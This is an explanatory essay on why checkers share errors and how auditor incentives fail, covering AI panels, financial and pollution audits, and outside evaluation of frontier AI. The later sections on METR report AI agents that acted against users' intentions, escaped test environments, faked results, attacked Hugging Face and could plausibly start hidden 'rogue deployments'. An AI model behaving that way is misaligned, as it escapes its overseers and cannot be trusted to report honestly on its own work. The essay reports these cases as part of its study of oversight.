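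A similar scheme could cover AI in hospitals. Several times a year, a college would send each hospital new cases with known answers, and grade both the AI system as installed and the staff working without it. This would catch faulty local set-ups that the developer's tests would miss, and show whether staff were losing skill. The cases would have to be new each time, because developers could train their systems on old ones. The scheme would work only for questions that somebody can already answer, and hospitals would probably not pay for it unless a law or an insurer required it.

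### Licensing, incomes and AI

Colleges have their own interests to protect. In the early 1600s London's College of Physicians fined and jailed Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge-trained doctor, for practising without its licence. The judge Edward Coke sided with Bonham in 1610, partly because the college kept half of the fines, which made it a judge in its own case. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that licensing mainly restricts competition and that certification would be enough. Under certification, anyone could practise, and customers could decide whether to insist on a certificate.

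There is good evidence that licensing raises incomes. Kleiner and Krueger found in 2013 that it was associated with about 18 percent higher wages in the United States. There is less evidence that it improves quality, but Anderson, Brown and colleagues found that licensing American midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. Higher incomes can be useful if they persuade people to undertake training that benefits others. But a college can also keep incomes high by admitting fewer people, which leaves fewer checkers. Proficiency testing carries less of this risk because it doesn't limit how many people may do the work, and in American laboratories federal rules set the pass mark.

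Medical bodies have begun to adapt their rules to AI. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American licensing boards, advised that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. That responsibility gives doctors a private incentive to stay able to check the AI's work. The same year, the American College of Radiology launched a recognition programme for hospitals that keep an inventory of their AI and monitor how well the tools work. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recently published a curriculum for using AI safely, according to Pedersen and colleagues.

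Training doctors in AI literacy may not be enough to stop wrong AI advice from misleading them. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had this training, and recommends directly measuring how well clinicians perform with and without AI. The yearly test for people who read cervical smears already measures performance without AI, and takes each person two hours.

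## Why many checkers can make the same mistake

Hospitals, courts and scientific journals often have several people check the same thing, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785, shows that a majority vote on whether a claim is true or false becomes more reliable as checkers are added, if each is right more than half the time and they make their mistakes independently. Its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of checkers grows. If each checker is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, a majority of nine 90 percent and a majority of 25 about 98 percent.

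Adding checkers may not improve accuracy at all if their verdicts aren't independent. If nine checkers all copy their verdict from one source that is right 70 percent of the time, their vote is also right 70 percent of the time.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that, from the votes alone, a panel that is unanimously wrong looks exactly like one that is unanimously right. Some disagreement is normal even in an excellent panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent on about 61 percent of questions. If a panel disagrees much less than this, after allowing for easy questions and differences in skill, its errors are probably correlated.

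### A test with 27 computer programs

Engineers have used the same reasoning to make software safer. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

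The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one in a thousand cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared failures, because the students were told not to discuss the work and programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. The students probably found the same parts of the problem difficult. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

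Knight and Leveson tested the method on one small problem and concluded that it may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some of the method's supporters objected, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing the work. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't settle the matter for the most critical software, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

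Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program again because AI has made programs so cheap to write. But if the same model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect independent failures than when 27 students wrote them.

### How many independent checkers a panel is worth

Statisticians can express the loss of independence as a single number. If the errors of k independent checkers each have variance v, the error of their average has variance v/k. If the errors of each pair have correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k instead. The panel is then worth as much as a smaller number of independent checkers:

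effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Actual number of checkers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many checkers join.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones.

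The nine models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, 22 points short of the roughly 94 percent expected from independent models with the same individual error rates on questions of the same difficulty. The best single model scored 71.8 percent, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two similar datasets, the shortfall was 14 and 7.6 points, and the best model beat the vote. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

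Kohli tried several remedies. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. All but one of the more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap, and the exception closed more on one dataset but did worse than a simple vote on another. Choosing models from different developers helped little. The two most similar models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from competing companies.

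People did better on the same questions. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But this comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave. They could never all be wrong together, while a model that sided with a sensible minority was marked wrong. The low figure for the models is more reliable, since they were worth only 1.99 independent judges on a separate test whose correct answers weren't set by majority vote.

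In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found an even higher average correlation between their errors, 0.77. That would make the three worth only 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates the problem, because Spiro measured error as the distance between the forecast and what happened. By that measure, even independent forecasters will make similar errors on events that are hard to predict. For example, two people who independently give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads will make the same error every time.

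### When two checkers accept the same false claim

Often there is no panel, just one model checking another. The danger is then that both accept a false claim. If one checker accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the other accepts p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one checker accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, 0.5 percent of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5 percent do, five times as many. At worst, the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one misses, so 5 percent get past both.

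*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured these quantities for pairs drawn from 15 openly available models. It tested the models' written answers about whether claims were true, and also probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity. With both methods set to accept equally many claims, pairs of models accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims when judged by their written answers and 9.1 percent when judged by one kind of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

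Many organisations try to avoid shared errors by using a checker from a different developer. In this study, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other kind of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Under the formula, a less accurate partner can cancel most of the benefit of lower correlation. If two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. But if the new partner accepts 25 percent of false claims, joint acceptance rises to 9.5 percent. Some of the partners from other families were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues removed that imbalance, the benefit of mixing families was still at most about one percentage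 point.

The paper also gives a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models each accept both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they share an error, because one of those claims must be false. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models in a pair accepted in writing were false, and this test could prove that at least 2 to 11 percent were. The test misses cases where both models consistently get the comparison backwards. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so the error rates are weak evidence about models that can reason before answering.

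### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become more alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models shared a developer.

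*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models grade similar models too generously. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model 51 percent.

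These studies compare models of different ability at one time, so they don't prove that making a model better makes its errors more like other models' errors. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce some of the pattern, since two excellent models will both "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. And the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, neither study suggests that progress alone will make models' errors independent.

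Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5 percent right, and the majority vote got 84.3 percent. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, though some of that agreement is chance because each question had only three wrong options.

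At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time, so the 98.4 percent figure doesn't establish Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped a lawyer who didn't know which model to trust.

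### People who consult the same model

Human checkers can lose their independence by using the same AI. If two doctors each misread 10 percent of scans, independently of each other, both misread the same scan 1 percent of the time. If both then start following a model that misreads 5 percent, each doctor makes half as many mistakes, but the second doctor no longer catches any of the first one's, so the share of scans that both misread rises to 5 percent.

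Spiro looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, by comparing forecasts made just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with forecasts from about three months later. The forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but the shift was no larger than could be explained by people moving towards the truth. This is weak evidence of safety, because the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, few people can have relied on chatbots so early, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

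If people learn from AI, it can also make their errors less alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer* (2025), one group had AI help with the first 15 cases and then worked alone on the next 15. On those, they shared fewer errors than a control group, and their collective accuracy was 95.8 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for the control group. Both groups were less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors had been independent.

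People can also decide before they see the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. The researchers used more than 41,000 existing judgments, on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos, to compare this procedure with showing people the AI's advice. They calculated that it would have been more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points, and would have needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

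All of the gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the separate procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted their own judgment usually ignored it. The second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, sided with its mistake more than half the time, because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as an AI. Keeping checkers apart prevents them from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with students had already shown.

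### Why everyone picks the same model

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. This can happen even if everyone chooses sensibly. Suppose model A gets 5 percent of yes-or-no claims wrong and model B gets 7 percent wrong. A person who thinks only of their own answers will choose A. If everyone does, their answers never conflict, and A's errors go unnoticed.

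If some people use B and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, both models are wrong about 2.6 percent of claims. On the other 2.4 percent that A gets wrong, the models' answers differ, so someone can investigate and publish a correction. Everyone benefits from these corrections, but B's users get two more wrong answers per hundred than A's users do. Each of them would rather someone else used B, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

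Competition gives some people a private reason to use a different AI from their rivals. An investor who uses the same one as everyone else will seldom spot an opportunity that the others have missed. Kim and colleagues cite a model by Manish Raghavan in which competitors can gain by choosing different AIs, even less accurate ones. A patient who wants to know a safe dose has no competitive reason to use a different AI from other patients.

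Job applicants depend on diversity in a similar way, because a second employer may correct the first one's misjudgment. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was a mistake. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who both worked on the study, had argued earlier that monoculture can even help applicants on average, since those who get offers have more choice about where to work.

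Diversity can also disappear because models learn from people who have learned from models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this mathematically. Each person starts with an independent clue about some fact, then repeatedly averages their own opinion with those of the people they listen to. An AI system also publishes a weighted average of everyone's opinions, people adjust their views towards it, and the system retrains on the result. Ideally, every original clue would get equal weight.

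If the system retrains quickly, it mostly absorbs opinions it has already influenced, along with the views of the largest or most vocal group. Slower retraining avoids this, but past a certain speed, no way of weighting the training data reliably improves on having no AI, unless the designer knows in detail who listens to whom.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare this single system with several local ones, each trained on people who know about a particular topic. The local systems improve learning in every situation they consider, because a mistake about one topic doesn't spread to the others. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, though it could improve others. In this model, nobody receives new evidence after the start, and the AI learns only from people's opinions. A system that can run experiments or check proofs would do better.

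### One accurate checker or several weaker ones

Monoculture may seem a minor problem if it means that everyone uses the best model. A majority vote of five independent checkers who are each right 80 percent of the time is right only 94 percent of the time, so a single checker who is right 98 percent of the time does better. It takes nine such checkers to match the single one, and if their errors are correlated, perhaps no number would be enough. The results from Kohli and from Colombian law support this view, as does the finding by Gorbett and colleagues that accuracy reduced shared errors more than diversity did.

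But somebody has to find out which checker is best. Kohli and Manrique and colleagues could do so because they already had the answers. On a new type of question, a user may have no better guide than the developer's own claims. Agreement between checkers still has some value then. In the experiment reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions with advice from five AIs. When all five agreed, their advice was highly accurate, and people did well by following it.

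A weaker checker can also be useful without a vote, by showing where to look for errors. Suppose the 98 percent checker is paired with an independent one that is right 80 percent of the time, and a person investigates whenever they disagree. In 1,000 cases the better checker makes 20 mistakes, and the disagreements reveal 16 of them. But the weaker checker also disagrees with 196 correct answers, so the person has to investigate 212 cases. If the second checker were right 95 percent of the time, 68 investigations would find 19 mistakes. It therefore makes sense to rely on the most accurate checker for the answer and to add a second one that is nearly as accurate and as different as possible.

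### What makes errors more independent

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers build in diversity deliberately. They work out how components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. A checker can do the same by asking what the claimant and the earlier checkers all relied on, and then using something else.

New evidence usually helps more than another opinion. Several of the Colombian questions that nearly every model got wrong depended on a document the models didn't have or a court ruling too recent for their training data. Looking up the ruling would have helped, but asking a sixteenth model wouldn't have. A blood test can show that a dose is too high even if every chatbot and textbook recommends it. Rerunning a study's analysis, which AI is making cheaper, can catch a calculation error but not bad readings from a faulty thermometer. An official assigned to argue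 against a report can't correct its sources without other sources.

Checking the same evidence with a different method can also help. A programmer can run code that two models have approved, and a proof checker such as Lean can reject an argument that ten models have accepted. These checks have their own weaknesses, but not the ones that models share because they learned from the same text.

Even partial independence between checkers' errors can help a lot. If the average correlation among Kohli's nine models fell from 0.39 to 0.20, they would be worth 3.5 independent checkers instead of 2.2. If the correlation stayed at 0.39, no number of extra models could raise the figure to 3.5.

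## Auditors and outside evaluators

An auditor with good evidence and a sound method may still hide what it finds, because it could lose a client by reporting honestly. This risk arises whenever a company chooses and pays its own auditor, as is usual in financial accounting and in many kinds of safety and environmental auditing. The company wants a favourable report, and the investors, customers and neighbours who want an accurate one don't hire the auditor.

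Suppose an auditor finds a problem that the client would like to keep quiet. Reporting it would lose the auditor future business worth F. If the auditor says nothing, somebody discovers this with probability p, and the auditor then loses L through fines, lawsuits and departing clients. Silence pays if

F > pL.

Suppose a client's business is worth 200 to an auditor, and staying silent about a problem carries a 2 percent chance of discovery and a loss of 5,000 if discovered. Silence then saves the auditor 200 and costs it 100 on average. Leniency can spread even if no auditor makes this calculation, because some auditors are stricter by temperament and clients who shop around will leave them for more lenient ones.

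Strict auditing has some commercial value. A bank may charge less interest to a company whose auditor it trusts, so a company with sound accounts has a reason to hire a strict one. But the bank has to know which auditors are strict, and an audit is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after reading it. Readers usually learn that an audit was poor only if the company collapses.

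### Financial audits after Enron

In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron's managers. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after investors learned that it had hidden large debts. At the time, the big accounting firms mostly checked one another's work. Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen came out a month after the bankruptcy.

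The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave auditors less to lose by being honest. It moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, and it barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that inspects auditors and can fine or bar them. Its inspections made bad audits more likely to be discovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, supervises the board. Most of the board's money comes from a levy on listed companies, so the auditors it inspects can't cut off its funds.

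Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The researchers knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

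Inspections seem to help. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies according to whether their countries admitted PCAOB inspectors. Auditors the inspectors could visit were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Still, in 2024 inspectors judged that 39 percent of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46 percent the year before. Inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence can also reach the right conclusion.

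An inspection also works best when the auditor doesn't know which audits the inspectors will pick. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained the board's secret lists of audits to inspect. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for revising its work on those audits.

The PCAOB is shrinking. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold it into the SEC, and only the Senate's budget rules kept the measure out of the final law. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about an eighth less than in 2025, but the SEC still has to approve it. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn 2026) reported that the board planned to close the office that represents investors. The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring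 the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

It's too early to say whether these changes will make audits worse. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, also wants to overhaul inspections so that they find poor audits sooner, which would make those audits more likely to be caught. But Umesh adds that the board will aim its enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An auditor who overlooks a problem that hasn't yet cost investors money may be less likely to be penalized.

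### Why borrowers pay for their own credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally bought these ratings in printed manuals, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. This created a conflict of interest, because the agencies now earned their income from the borrowers they rated. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers had created a free-rider problem by making it easy for investors to read ratings without paying for them.

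The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. A US Senate inquiry found that more than 90 percent of the top-rated securities built from risky 2006 and 2007 mortgages later fell to junk status. Bad models of the housing market explain part of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the fees also contributed. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. The other compared how a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid agency rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

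Borrowers could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only the most generous. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main agencies to agree to charge up front, which made shopping around less attractive. Two years later the Senate voted to have a public board choose which agency would give each new complex security its first rating. The final law replaced this requirement with a study, and the SEC never set up the board.

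### The Gujarat experiment

Nobody can say what that board would have achieved, but a similar reform has been properly tested in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the pollution regulator. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons and measures pollutants in its air and water. The safeguards looked strong on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

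But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 240 plants to continue as before. For the other 233, they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

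1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small margin.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges did not compete for audits of these plants.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

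Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors there. This let them measure how much auditors misreported under each system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
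| Excess of passing readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

("Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.)

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just under the limit because these would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new system reduced false passes by about 80 percent, but far more readings still fell just below the limit in the audits than in the back-checks.

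Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

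The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and usually remained over the limit. This is consistent with the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Plants had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

### Why nobody can separate the four changes

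Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor but could still bargain over the fee, the auditor might again receive too little to do the work. A generous flat fee wouldn't stop a plant from secretly paying the auditor extra. Back-checks would have less effect if plants could still choose their auditors, because an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business.

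An auditor gains by misreporting when F > pL, where F is what the auditor earns by pleasing the plant, p is the chance of discovery and L is the loss if discovered. Random assignment removes future business from F, but the plant can still offer a bribe. If the auditor would lose 5,000 on discovery, a 2 percent chance of discovery makes any bribe above 100 worth taking. At a 20 percent chance, the bribe has to exceed 1,000, which may be more than the plant would save by hiding its pollution.

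The accuracy pay began a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for trends in both groups. The later start wasn't part of the random design, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Higher pay alone probably didn't make auditors honest, because doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping it, while their average fee rose by only about 21,000.

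The research team raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment doesn't show who would pay for such a system permanently. The regulator evidently found the results persuasive, since it began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

### Who assesses frontier AI now

Outside assessment of the most capable AI systems mostly depends on agreements between developers and a few small organisations. The best known, METR, relies on donations, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free computing credits. Some other evaluators are businesses. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for developers, raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Governments also test models, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute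 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

METR has had more access to AI companies than most outsiders. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a risk assessment that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. A customer could hardly have established this by testing the public products.

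METR is funded by donations, which protects it from the usual conflict over fees, but it still depends on developers for expensive resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Without the credits, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or do less analysis. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made the credits conditional on the findings, but an evaluator that expects to need more has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer that provides them.

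Stan also reports that METR's analysis used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so the two may have shared some blind spots. METR could reduce this risk by having people or another developer's model reread a sample.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst incidents, it wants much broader access, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations and permitted to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

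In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, access to evidence was less of a problem than permission to publish it. METR had to leave out most of its key evidence at Anthropic's request, but it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and could freely state its main conclusions about risk.

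Secrecy of this kind isn't unusual in auditing, since investors never see most of the invoices behind a company's accounts. But a PCAOB inspector can examine the auditor's files and report on whether they support the audit opinion. Nobody has the right to do the same with METR's files, so readers have to trust both its honesty and its judgement.

METR's record gives some reason for that trust. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, but Anthropic gave it access again in August and shared a private version of its next report. Another developer might react differently, though, and Anthropic may think a reputation for openness is worth the criticism.

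### What the new laws and agreements require

Several American governments have recently tried to make outside assessment depend less on a developer's goodwill. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems, and Stan reports that the state must certify them by the start of 2028. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by the start of 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

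OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because they could add Californian standards to national and international ones that are still developing. Registration should keep out people with no qualifications. It will do less about auditors who are qualified but lenient, as Gujarat's certified auditors were, unless the state can identify them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. This guarantees auditors some work but gives developers no reason to prefer strict auditors. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, so many plants bought the cheapest report they could get.

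The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser than either state's rules. The AI companies that signed it agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. The firm that designed a developer's controls could also assess them, which is roughly what Sarbanes-Oxley stopped auditors from doing.

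The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. A developer certified by one of them would find it easier to defend itself in a lawsuit, but would not be fully protected.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

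These schemes draw on what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". A government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these organisations, which compete for their business. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

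The case for private verifiers rests on expertise and speed. Legislators and government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and the technology can change before an agency finishes writing a rule. A private verifier can pay higher salaries than a government and revise its tests every month. Competition should reward verifiers that find cheaper or better ways to check the same thing.

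*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, accepts much of this but objects that, in the main proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Competition would then reward verifiers for pleasing developers, as it rewarded auditors in Gujarat for pleasing plants. This incentive grows when a certificate brings legal benefits. For example, an earlier version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards.

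Hadfield's design discourages lenient verification by letting the government take away the licence of a verifier whose clients cause too much harm. How well this works depends on how often harm occurs. If a lenient verifier's clients cause 500 reported incidents a year and a strict verifier's clients cause 50, the government will soon notice. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient verifier this quickly. Suppose lenient verification leaves a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and strict verification leaves 0.1 percent. After ten years, a lenient verifier still has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record, compared with about 99 percent for a strict one.

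Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision. American banks have long had some choice of supervisor, and the system has often worked. But in 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, changed its charter and so moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised. Countrywide was close to failure within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. Supervisors applying the same rules can also differ in strictness. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn on a fixed schedule, and reported in 2014 that the federal ones downgraded banks about twice as often. A bank free to choose between them could therefore pick the more lenient one.

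AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a developer's safety. An insurer that is too lenient loses money, even if the client is satisfied with the inspection. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when they exploded.

Insurance works less well for very large harms. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 2 percent of the loss and has little financial reason to care about the rest. Insurers also know much less about rogue AI agents than Hartford's engineers could learn about boilers from thousands of examples. Insurance therefore looks most promising for harms that are common enough to price and that victims can prove in court.

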